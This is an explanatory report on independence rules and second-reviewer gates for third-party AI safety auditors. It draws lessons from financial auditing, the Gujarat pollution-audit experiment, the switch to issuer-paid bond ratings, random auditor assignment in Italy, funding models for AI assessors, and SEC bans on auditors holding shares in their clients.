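# Independence Rules and Second-Reviewer Gates for AI Safety Auditors

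## What independence means and why assessors fail without it

Auditor independence is an assessor's freedom from ties and pressures that could bias its judgment of the organisation it examines. The idea comes from financial auditing, where an accounting firm checks a company's books for investors who cannot check them themselves. It now matters for artificial intelligence because developers, the companies that build the most capable systems, make claims about how dangerous those systems are and how well their safeguards work, but keep much of the evidence confidential. Customers, regulators and the public need someone else to examine that evidence, and a reason to believe the findings.

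Independence rules limit who may assess a developer, who may pay for the work and what else the assessor may do for the company. A second-reviewer gate requires a qualified person outside the assessment team to approve the work before anyone can issue a report or certificate. Financial auditors have worked under both for decades.

### Kinds of assessment

A developer that tests its own model before release is doing a self-assessment. It knows the most about the system and also gains the most from a good result. A bank that tests the same model before buying access is a customer checking a supplier. It has good reason to be strict, but it tests for its own purposes and seldom publishes what it finds. A third party neither built the system nor plans to buy it, and reports for the benefit of other people.

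Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a company's internal audit department is, on its own, too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance. They therefore reject calling such a department independent, as some companies may do when it does not answer to the product teams.

Model evaluation, audit and certification are easy to confuse. Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that gives real help with biological weapons unless certain filters are running. A model evaluation measures how much help the model gives, and its result is a number or a description. An audit examines claims, systems or practices against stated criteria and ends in a signed conclusion. Here, an auditor would ask whether the developer ran the evaluation properly, whether the filters were running in the version that customers received, and whether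 managers followed the release rule. Certification is the formal decision, based on an assessment, that the developer meets the criteria. Even an excellent evaluation can leave the auditor's questions unanswered, because testing a model reveals little about the company that runs it.

Third-party assessments vary in depth. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, distinguishes two kinds. In a confirmatory assessment, an outsider examines how the developer ran its tests and whether the conclusions follow. In a robustness assessment, the outsider applies its own methods.

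Brundage and his co-authors define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of frontier developers' claims about safety and security, together with ongoing evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Frontier systems are general-purpose ones no more than a year behind the best. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power went into training. The definition also includes evaluation against standards because verification alone is worth little when a company claims only something trivial, such as having thought about safety before a release. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess developers and would gain from a market in audits. Their account of current practice is still unflattering to assessors, since they wrote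 that auditing in their sense did not yet exist as of December 2025.

### Who assesses AI developers today

A small group of specialists does most of the work that comes close to independent assessment. The outside testers in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) include SecureBio for biological risks, Apollo Research for covert and deceptive behaviour by models, METR for risks from models that act autonomously, and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The British institute has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. METR has worked with developers on models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access to models and free usage, according to its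 *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In an early 2026 pilot, METR also studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Developers take part in nearly all of this work voluntarily, under confidential contracts that they negotiate case by case, and Brundage and colleagues found that assessors rarely get more than a few weeks. Demand is about to grow, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have reportedly agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026), and an Illinois law will require the largest developers to commission independent audits from 2028 (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

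### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants have the most developed vocabulary for what such assessors need. Their international code of ethics, written by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants and included in a handbook from the professional body ACCA (2025), divides independence into two kinds. Independence in fact, which the code calls "independence of mind", is a state of mind in which outside influences do not compromise the assessor's judgment. Independence in appearance is the absence of ties so significant that a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude they had compromised the assessor's judgment.

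An evaluator who owns shares in a developer may still judge its model honestly, but nobody outside could know. Another evaluator may go easy on a company because she hopes to work there, even though she has no ties that anyone could list. Since outsiders cannot inspect an evaluator's state of mind, independence rules have to restrict ties instead, and they will sometimes exclude an honest person.

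The code sorts the dangers to independence into five threats, with wording general enough to carry over to AI. The examples here are invented.

- Self-interest: a financial or other interest sways the assessor's judgment. A lead evaluator owns shares in the developer, and a bad report would lower their value.
- Self-review: the assessor has to judge its own earlier work. A consultancy writes a developer's safety policy in the spring and audits that policy in the autumn.
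- Advocacy: the assessor has promoted the developer's position so far that its objectivity suffers. An evaluation group tells a legislature that a company's safeguards are adequate, and a month later has to test them.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the assessor too sympathetic. The same three people have tested every model from one developer for four years and count its safety staff among their friends.
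- Intimidation: real or perceived pressure deters the assessor from acting objectively. A manager at the developer, reading a critical draft, remarks that the company has not yet decided who will get early access to its next model.

One situation can create several threats at once, and intimidation like that in the last example can occur without an explicit remark. Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors need good relations with developers to get access to future models, and so may feel an unspoken pressure to avoid findings that could lose them that access. An assessor that turns down money removes one source of self-interest but still has an interest in keeping its access.

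### Audit quality as two probabilities

Why these threats matter so much becomes clearer with a definition from the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo. In *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) she defined the quality of an audit as the probability, in the market's estimation, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. In symbols:

quality = P(discovers the flaw) × P(reports the flaw, given that it has discovered it)

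Expertise, time and access make an auditor more likely to discover a problem. DeAngelo treated the chance that the auditor then reports it as the measure of the auditor's independence from the client.

Suppose an assessor has an 80% chance of noticing that a developer's safeguards fail under a certain kind of attack, and a 50% chance of reporting the failure if it notices. The public then learns of the flaw 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the time. Hiring better engineers who raise the chance of discovery to 95% increases that figure to only 47.5%. If the assessor keeps the same engineers but becomes independent enough to report 90% of what it finds, the figure rises to 72%. Better engineers can never raise it above 50% while the assessor reports only half of what they find. Independence can't make up for poor detection either, since a wholly independent assessor with a 10% chance of noticing anything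 is nearly useless. Poor detection is a current concern in AI because, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

DeAngelo's definition concerns the market's estimate of the two probabilities because investors, like the users of an AI system, cannot observe either one. They have to infer the chance of reporting from the auditor's visible ties, which is why independence in appearance matters as well as independence in fact.

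### Experiments on unconscious bias

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether an auditor's tie to a client changes what the auditor believes. If it does, honest auditors are at risk too, and not only those who see a flaw and keep quiet to protect their fee.

Their first experiment used 139 working auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, with an average of five years' experience. Each read five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half of them that the company in the case had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they were working for a potential outside investor. Everything else was the same. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the investor group. If the role made no difference,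 a gap at least that large would arise by chance about four times in a hundred. The auditors' own valuations leaned the same way, but the researchers report that this difference was not statistically significant.

Eight percentage points is a modest effect, but the manipulation was very weak. The participants had no client, no fee at stake and no need to defend their answers. They also had reason to be on guard, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

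To find out what in the relationship biases judgment, the researchers turned to paid volunteers from the public. In the second experiment, 112 people in groups of four played the buyer and seller of a fictitious company and an agent for each. The agents first gave their principals a public valuation, then wrote a private one that only the experimenter would see. For the private valuation, they were told to be as impartial as possible and offered a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of an expert panel's estimate. The panel had valued the company at $14 million. Although all the agents had read the same documents, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

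The agents were partly aware of their bias. When asked how much their role had biased them, they gave an average rating of 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. But when the researchers asked for the bias in dollars, the buyers' agents thought they had gone too low by about $130,000, while they were actually $4.2 million below the experts. They corrected for far too little of the bias even though they had a financial incentive to correct it.

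How the agents were paid made no detectable difference to their private valuations. Some received a flat fee, some received a share of their principal's gains, and some depended on the principal choosing to give them more business afterwards. In the third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received the same flat fee and the researchers varied how close agent and principal were, from never meeting to a few minutes of friendly conversation. The gap between the two sides appeared again ($16.5 million against $11.3 million), and closeness did not significantly change it. Of these agents, 57% bet that their private figure was within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% were right.

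Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to a partisan matters more than money does. The evidence that answering to a partisan matters is good. The evidence that it matters more than money is weaker, since each experiment spread 56 agents over six conditions, and about nine people per condition is too few to rule out a moderate effect of pay or friendship. The volunteers had also just argued for one side in public, and some may have wanted to look consistent. Real auditors face lawsuits and loss of reputation, which no volunteer did. Moore and colleagues reply that those penalties are remote and uncertain while the client is present, and that penalties can deter only conduct people are aware of.

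The results also complicate DeAngelo's split between discovering a flaw and reporting it. An auditor who has come to believe that doubtful accounting is acceptable has concealed nothing, because she sees no flaw to report. So a lack of independence can also lower the chance of discovery, at least where the evidence is ambiguous. Evidence about AI safety is very often ambiguous. When an attack fails, for example, someone has to judge whether the safeguards are sound or the tester gave up too early, much as those auditors had to judge the cases they read.

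If this is right, choosing people of integrity will not solve the problem. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the process "moral seduction": professionals are often unaware of how far their conflicts of interest have compromised them. Disclosure also looks like a weak remedy. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in a 2002 article, summarised by James R. Martin, that investors cannot accurately adjust for a conflict after reading about it, and that disclosing one could make the auditor more biased. The three experiments show that people who could name their own conflict still failed to correct for it, but none tested disclosure to readers, so the claim about investors needs support from elsewhere.

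### Structural rules and workflow norms

The accountants' code acknowledges unconscious bias and recommends training and consultation to counter it. But its general method relies on the accountant to identify each threat, evaluate whether it is at an acceptable level, and reduce it or decline the work if it is not. The accountant judges what is acceptable by imagining what a reasonable and informed third party would conclude. If a tie has already biased the accountant's judgment, the accountant still uses that judgment to decide whether the tie is a problem.

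This is why much of what follows depends on distinguishing workflow norms from structural rules. A workflow norm is a practice that assessors are expected to follow but can skip without blocking the certificate. A structural rule is one whose breach blocks the certificate or triggers action by someone whom neither the assessment team nor the developer controls.

An evaluator who left a developer last year might want to lead an assessment of it. Under a workflow norm, she is expected to consider whether her old job might affect her judgment and write a note for the file. If she is busy and writes nothing, the assessment still goes ahead and the certificate comes out on time. Under a structural rule, an outside registry holds every lead assessor's employment history and refuses to register a certificate if the lead worked for the developer within the past two years, regardless of how objective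 she believes she is.

Whether a provision is a norm or structural depends on what happens when a tired team skips it and who would find out, however strict its wording. "The assessor shall consider all threats to independence" is mandatory, but it is still a norm if nobody ever checks. It becomes structural once an outside inspector reads the files and can withdraw the certificate.

Structural rules have drawbacks. Few people understand frontier systems well, many of them have worked for developers or hold their shares, and a strict rule can exclude an assessor who is more likely to find a flaw. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead assessor without such ties, but they concede that the lead could become a front for the person doing the real work. Structural rules also prohibit only the ties that somebody thought to list. Partly for that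 reason, the drafters of the accountants' code wanted a general duty to look for threats, so that nobody would assume a situation was allowed merely because no rule forbade it.

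## Who chooses the assessor and who pays

An assessor's most important tie is usually its contract with the company it examines. In most audit markets, that company chooses the assessor, pays it and can hire another the next year, so the assessor's income depends on a company that an honest report may hurt. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that they knew of no market for third-party audits in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly.

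AI assessors are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. They warn that when assessors compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate, assessment may turn into rubber-stamping, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

### When silence pays

Suppose an assessor has found a serious flaw and is deciding whether to report it. If it considers only money, silence pays when

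future profit from keeping the client > P(caught) × loss if caught

The loss includes fines, lawsuits and the other clients who leave once the story is out.

Suppose a developer brings its assessor $2 million a year in profit and would stay for another five years if the assessor kept silent. Silence is then worth $10 million, but exposure would cost the assessor $60 million. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the expected loss is 0.05 × $60 million = $3 million, and silence leaves the assessor $7 million better off on average. At a 20% chance, the expected loss rises to $12 million, and silence leaves the assessor $2 million worse off. The gain and the expected loss are equal at about 17%.

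This calculation assumes that an honest report loses the client and that silence keeps it. Some developers would accept a critical report and fix the problem. If the developer would leave only half the time, silence is worth $5 million and the balance point falls to about an 8% chance of detection. But a reputation for leniency can attract other clients. If it brought in a second developer on the same terms, silence would be worth $20 million and the balance point would rise to 33%.

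The $60 million is a generous assumption too, because an organisation can't lose more than it has. For an assessor worth $15 million, a 20% chance of ruin is an expected loss of only $3 million. Large penalties therefore deter small assessors less than they appear to, and most specialist AI assessors are small.

Few people calculate this deliberately. The experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman suggest that working for one side sways judgment without any calculation, so an assessor may favour the profitable answer while believing it is right. The inequality is still useful for judging reforms. If the client no longer chooses the assessor, the assessor gains less by staying silent, and repeat tests raise the chance of being caught.

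### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of such reforms comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits in three seasons of the year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state pollution regulator.

The old system had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But the regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them, so the safeguards were only workflow norms. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost about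 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try something else. Their sample was all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under a new system for the audit years 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

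- The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work with a small margin.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spots, typically ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check, but nobody announced the visits. The colleges never audited plants of this class themselves.
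- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. They found 56% of readings within the legal limits, 29 percentage points lower than the auditors had reported. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59%. About 73% of the auditors' particle readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors were apparently making up readings that complied, but not by enough to look suspicious.

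Under the new system, the 29-point gap shrank by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the particle readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 in the second year. At plants under the new system, these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

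Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator enforced the limits. It issued closure warnings or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where a plant exceeded it tenfold, so only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest report. Part of the average reduction comes from a few plants with extreme readings, and capping those readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

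Every plant in the new system received all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show what central payment would have done alone. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would work separately. An auditor on a flat fee could pocket the money or take a bribe on top if there were no back-checks. Even with back-checks, an auditor that wanted to be rehired would still gain from being known as lenient unless auditors were assigned at random.

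There is some evidence about the effects of individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution at the new-system plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, though the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at old-system plants after a back-check on one of their other clients.

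If each reading has an independent 20% chance of being back-checked, an auditor that falsifies ten readings has only about an 11% chance (0.8 to the tenth power) of escaping every check. The same method would suit AI assessments that produce a measurement. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model and compare scores, provided it had the same access as the first team and somebody had preserved that version. A conclusion such as "the safeguards are adequate" would be harder to back-check, because two honest teams can disagree about it and no single measurement would settle it.

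The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so they did not test whether industry or government would pay for one. They estimate that the scheme cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

### Bond ratings before and after 1974

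A change in the credit rating industry better isolates the effect of who pays. Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap to study how the switch affected ratings.

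Jiang and colleagues compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in borrowers' finances cannot explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings as well. The average rise was about 20% of one rating category, which the researchers estimate lowered the issuer's interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved it $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

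The agency's ratings rose only for bonds expected to bring it higher fees, or whose issuers had weaker credit and so more to gain from a better grade. This pattern makes it unlikely that the agency was just correcting ratings that had been too harsh before 1974. The effect is small, which is somewhat reassuring, but these ratings were public and anyone could compare them with a competitor's, while few AI assessments face such a comparison.

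The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends having issuers pay for their ratings. It concludes that, despite the conflict of interest, this gives the market a stronger and less biased signal than investor-paid or government-sponsored ratings do. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, those with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years.

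Both findings can be true. If an agency raised every grade by one step, the best bonds would still default least. An investor choosing between bonds mainly needs them ranked correctly and can tolerate some inflation in the grades. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs the grade itself to be accurate, so the same inflation would do more damage in AI.

### Appointment by a board committee, by lot or by a regulator

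The mildest reform leaves the choice of auditor inside the company but takes it away from the managers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires US listed companies to have a committee of independent directors appoint the auditor, set its fee and oversee its work. A finance director who dislikes a finding can no longer simply dismiss the auditor.

Managers can still influence the committee, which relies on them for much of its information, and the company still pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues discussed the Act's other provisions, including a new body to oversee auditors, and concluded that they knew of no reform enacted anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

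An audit committee protects shareholders from managers who might deceive them, and shareholders generally want to know if the accounts are false. The people a dangerous AI model might harm, however, are mostly outside the company. Its shareholders may lose money if an assessor delays a release, and the committee's directors answer to those shareholders. A committee would help if a manager hid a problem from the board, but much less if the whole company preferred a favourable report.

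Drawing the assessor by lot takes the choice away from the company. Italian mayors chose the auditors who reviewed their local governments' budgets until a reform of August 2011 introduced a random draw. The reform took effect in each municipality when the existing auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) compared municipalities that had already changed with those still waiting.

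After the reform, the share of auditors who served a second term fell from 57% to 1%. The share who lived in the municipality they audited fell from 31% to 1% or less, as did the share who had the same surname as a local politician, which had been 7%. Municipalities with a randomly drawn auditor increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. They did this without cutting spending, by collecting more property tax, mainly from people who had not been paying.

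Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the audits, and Italian municipal auditors advise towns as well as check their accounts. Still, the pattern fits the silence inequality. The reform had a larger effect where the outgoing auditor was in a first term, and so could still be reappointed, than where the auditor could not be. Vannutelli calls this evidence suggestive.

In South Korea, a listed company picks its own auditor for six years and then must accept the financial regulator's choice for three. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, found that companies under this system tended to report their finances more faithfully, as measured mainly by how much they smoothed their profits from year to year. This is an association, which is weaker evidence than random assignment would give.

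Under either system, the organizations being audited shift their pressure to whoever runs the draw or makes the rules. In December 2019, Italy's large municipalities won back the right to appoint the head of their audit committees while negotiating with the national government over other fiscal measures. South Korea was overhauling its system after four years, while companies complained about the burden. An AI developer that could not choose its assessor would have a strong reason to lobby the office that made the choice.

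### Levies, insurers, customers, donors and governments

Changing who chooses the auditor does not necessarily change who pays. In Korea, a company has to pay the auditor that the regulator picks. Brundage and colleagues list several other ways to fund AI audits but do not yet recommend any, because there is so little evidence about how well they work.

One option is an industry-wide levy, with every developer paying a share into a pool that funds the assessors. Its proponents think even a small levy might support a much larger field. A charge of 0.1% on £66 billion of revenue would raise £66 million, which is the annual funding they report for the UK AI Security Institute. No developer could then punish an assessor by withholding a fee. But developers could regain much of their influence if their own trade association ran the pool. If a public body ran it, the largest developers could still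 lobby for a lower levy after a critical report. Fixing the rate in law for several years would make that harder.

An insurer that covers a developer's losses pays when the developer has an accident, so it wants an accurate estimate of the risk. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work for the AI Underwriting Company, therefore consider insurers natural employers for auditors.

However, an insurer has no financial reason to investigate harms that its policy excludes, or to care how far losses exceed its maximum payout, and the worst AI accidents could well fall into either category. Insurers have also been asking governments to let them exclude AI risks. Developers are also insurers' customers, and can switch to an insurer with less demanding auditors. Making cover compulsory, with a minimum set by law, would address some of these objections but leave the largest losses uninsured.

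Businesses that buy AI systems for hospitals, banks and other high-stakes uses could pay for assessments too. They want to know about faults, much as investors did when they paid for bond ratings. But each can save money by waiting for another to commission the assessment. They would also have little reason to pay for tests of dangers to other people, or of systems that a developer uses only internally.

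Philanthropists and governments can pay for those tests, but assessors that rely on their money come under different pressures. A foundation can change its priorities, and an assessor with one dominant donor may hesitate to contradict that donor's views. Epoch AI's *Support Us* reports a single gift of $22.7 million to the research group from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. A government can cut an institute's budget, or hint that a harsh report would be unwelcome while ministers are seeking investment from the company concerned. Having several donors, or a budget guaranteed for some years, reduces any one funder's power over the assessor.

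### Objections on cost, expertise and effort

Companies complain first about cost. The average audit fee for a listed South Korean company more than doubled after 2017, from 125 million won to 283 million, according to the Asia Business Daily's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*. Part of the increase came from new standards for audit hours in the same reforms. The newspaper's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views on the Relaxation of the Periodic Auditor Appointment System* cites one extreme case, a company whose fee rose from 23 million won to 422 million in a year.

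A company that must accept a particular auditor cannot bargain, so the auditor can overcharge. Gujarat avoided this problem by fixing the fee in advance. Higher fees under assignment may also partly pay for work that auditors were not doing before. Herald Business reported in June 2026 that average audit fees in South Korea fell by about 7% between 2023 and 2026, after companies began to return to auditors of their own choice. The regulator there is worried enough to promise an immediate inspection of any audit if the fee is abnormally low or the hours drop sharply without good reason.

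The shortage of experts is more serious for AI. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised assessment organisations employed only a few hundred people full time, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. These organisations also specialise in different risks, so if a lottery assigned a biosecurity group to test a model for deception, the report would be independent but worthless. Vannutelli found a similar tension in Italy, where the effects of random assignment increased with the auditors' expertise, and she suggests there may be a trade-off between reducing bias and retaining knowledge.

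A regulator could draw lots only among assessors qualified for the particular risk, or assign a consortium that covers several. It could also make assignments last longer than a year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for work where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. The pool of assessors can also grow. Almost 14,000 new auditors joined the Italian list after the reform. They made up about 60% of the pool and had as much general accounting experience as the old ones. But Italy had plenty of accountants to recruit. Drawing lots adds little if only two teams in the world can carry out a certain test.

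The last objection is that an assessor assigned by lottery and paid from a pool doesn't have to please clients, but can't lose them through careless work either. Random assignment probably does weaken the incentive to work carefully where clients value accuracy, and Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat's corrupt market. Their accuracy bonus is one remedy. South Korea's regulator intends to use another, assigning more companies to audit firms that do better work. Both require someone to measure quality, which again raises the difficulty of back-checking a judgment.

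### How AI assessors are funded

METR gets most of its funding from donations. It reports that its supporters include the Audacious Project, several large foundations and the UK AI Security Institute, and that a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and, according to its *Why donate?*, refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. That rule seems to have become stricter. *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an apparently earlier post by METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

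Apollo Research takes nearly the opposite view and generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to grow into a normal industry. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, as statutory bans on contingent fees do. Apollo also takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of its evaluation.

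These limits prevent the most obvious ways of buying a result. They barely change the silence inequality, because an assessor paid a flat fee still has a reason to keep the developer willing to renew it. Apollo also enforces its own policy, and METR its own rules on donations, so both are workflow norms.

Government institutes do not depend on clients or donors. The British institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff when Brundage and colleagues wrote, while the American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had far less. Government money also reaches private assessors, as METR's list of supporters shows. An assessor that relied on such a grant might find it awkward to criticise the institute's own evaluations.

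AI companies have also given METR a "significant" quantity of free tokens, meaning free use of their models, and Barnes listed free model access among her organisation's conflicting incentives. Whether this counts as payment depends on how the assessor uses it. A financial auditor does not pay to look at a client's books, and tokens spent on testing the donor's own model are much the same. But METR also uses free tokens for research and engineering, and if it would otherwise have to buy them, they save it money just as a donation would.

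Suppose a developer's free tokens save an assessor $500,000 a year on its other research, or $2.5 million over five years. If exposure would cost the assessor $60 million, staying silent is profitable whenever the chance of being caught is below about 4%. This temptation is much weaker than that of the $10 million contract. The assessor could nearly remove it by accepting free tokens only for the assessment itself and buying the rest, or by having the developer commit to a fixed amount for several years regardless of the findings. At the least, it could publish the value of the free tokens so that readers can compare it with the assessor's budget.

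Access to unreleased models is harder to price than tokens, and may matter more to an organisation whose work depends on it. METR had taken no money from any of the four developers in its early 2026 pilot, but in its account of the pilot it acknowledged that its need for good relations with them had affected the work. It let companies withdraw without public notice, set a fairly high bar for objecting to their redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions.

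## Shareholdings, consulting work and staff movements that disqualify an assessor

Even when a developer neither chooses nor pays its assessor, the people doing the assessment may own shares in the developer, have helped design the safeguards they are examining, or hope to work for it. Financial regulators ban many such ties. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, sets out the forbidden ones in *17 CFR § 210.2–01* (2021), usually known as Rule 2-01.

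Under its general standard, the SEC will not recognise an accountant as independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the accountant could not judge impartially. The specific bans apply that standard, so a tie can disqualify an auditor even if it is not listed. These bans are structural rules because listed companies must file accounts audited by an independent accountant. A company whose auditor breaks one of them may have to pay for a new audit.

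### Shares held by auditors and their families

An audit firm is not independent if the firm itself, or any "covered person" in it, has a direct investment in the client. There is no minimum, so a single share is enough. Shares that belong to a covered person's spouse or dependants count too. The covered persons are:

- everyone on the audit team;
- the managers above them, up to the firm's chief executive, and anyone who helps to set the lead partner's pay or oversees the quality of the audit;
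- partners and managers who do ten or more hours of other work for the client;
- all other partners in the lead partner's office.

A junior accountant in another city may own some of the client's shares. Covered persons may own diversified funds that hold the client's shares. Someone who inherits shares has 30 days to sell them. An audit firm that takes on a new client must clear all forbidden holdings before it signs the contract or starts work.

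Bans on shareholdings can fail badly when staff monitor their own compliance, as an outside review of PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) showed in 2000. The SEC had ordered the review after finding that some of the firm's auditors owned shares in companies the firm audited. Almost half of the nearly 2,700 partners reported at least one violation, according to CNN's *SEC hits Pricewaterhouse* (2000), and the Journal of Accountancy put the total number of violations at more than 8,000. The 1998 merger that created PwC explained many of them, but the reviewer, Jess Fardella, found that it did not explain most. He concluded that relying on staff to monitor themselves had not worked.

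It is unknown whether any of this affected an audit. PwC's leaders insisted that it had not. The inquiry did not examine the question, but its investigators came across no evidence of any effect, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Probe of Leading Accounting Firm Finds Ethical Lapses*. *Critical of Special Report* (2000), a letter to the Journal of Accountancy, defended the firm by arguing that most of the violations were minor and inadvertent, and would not count as violations under rules the SEC had proposed.

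Those new rules, which the SEC adopted later that year in its *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, reduced the number of employees and relatives whose investments count against a firm. They also set conditions for a firm to keep its independence after one person's breach: the person did not know about it, the firm corrected it promptly, and the firm has a proper control system. For firms with more than 500 listed audit clients, that system must include automated tracking of partners' and managers' investments, yearly internal inspections and a way to discipline offenders. Banning investments by a few dozen people and having someone check their holdings is more useful than banning them for thousands of people who check themselves. *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020) made further allowances, including for student loans that auditors took out before they joined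 the audit and for ties that arise because a client merges with another company.

There is little direct evidence that banning client shares improves audits. The closest is *Auditor Stock Ownership, Investment Returns, and Audit Quality* (Eugster, Kallunki and colleagues, 2025), which found that more than half of Swedish auditors at the four largest firms owned shares in listed Swedish companies, and that these auditors tended to issue more aggressive and less conservative reports than colleagues without shares. But the study covers shares in general, not only shares in the auditors' own clients, and people who take risks with their own savings may be more relaxed about risky accounting. The main argument for the ban is that it is a small burden, since an accountant who has to sell one company's shares can buy another's the same day.

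### Equity and revenue in AI assessment

Brundage and colleagues point out that many experts on frontier AI hold equity in frontier developers, and that former employees may find it difficult to sell their shares at short notice because many of these companies are private. Excluding all of these experts could leave too few qualified people. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes that lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the developer and should disclose indirect conflicts, while everyone else on the audit should disclose any equity they hold.

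This is much weaker than the SEC's ban, which covers the most junior member of the team and the lead's own boss. An engineer who owns $2 million of a developer's shares and runs the tests on which the lead auditor relies would lose $100,000 if a damaging report lowered the share price by 5%. Even a lead who owned no shares would see only the results that the engineer produced. If the report disclosed her shareholding, readers would know about the problem but not how far to discount the results.

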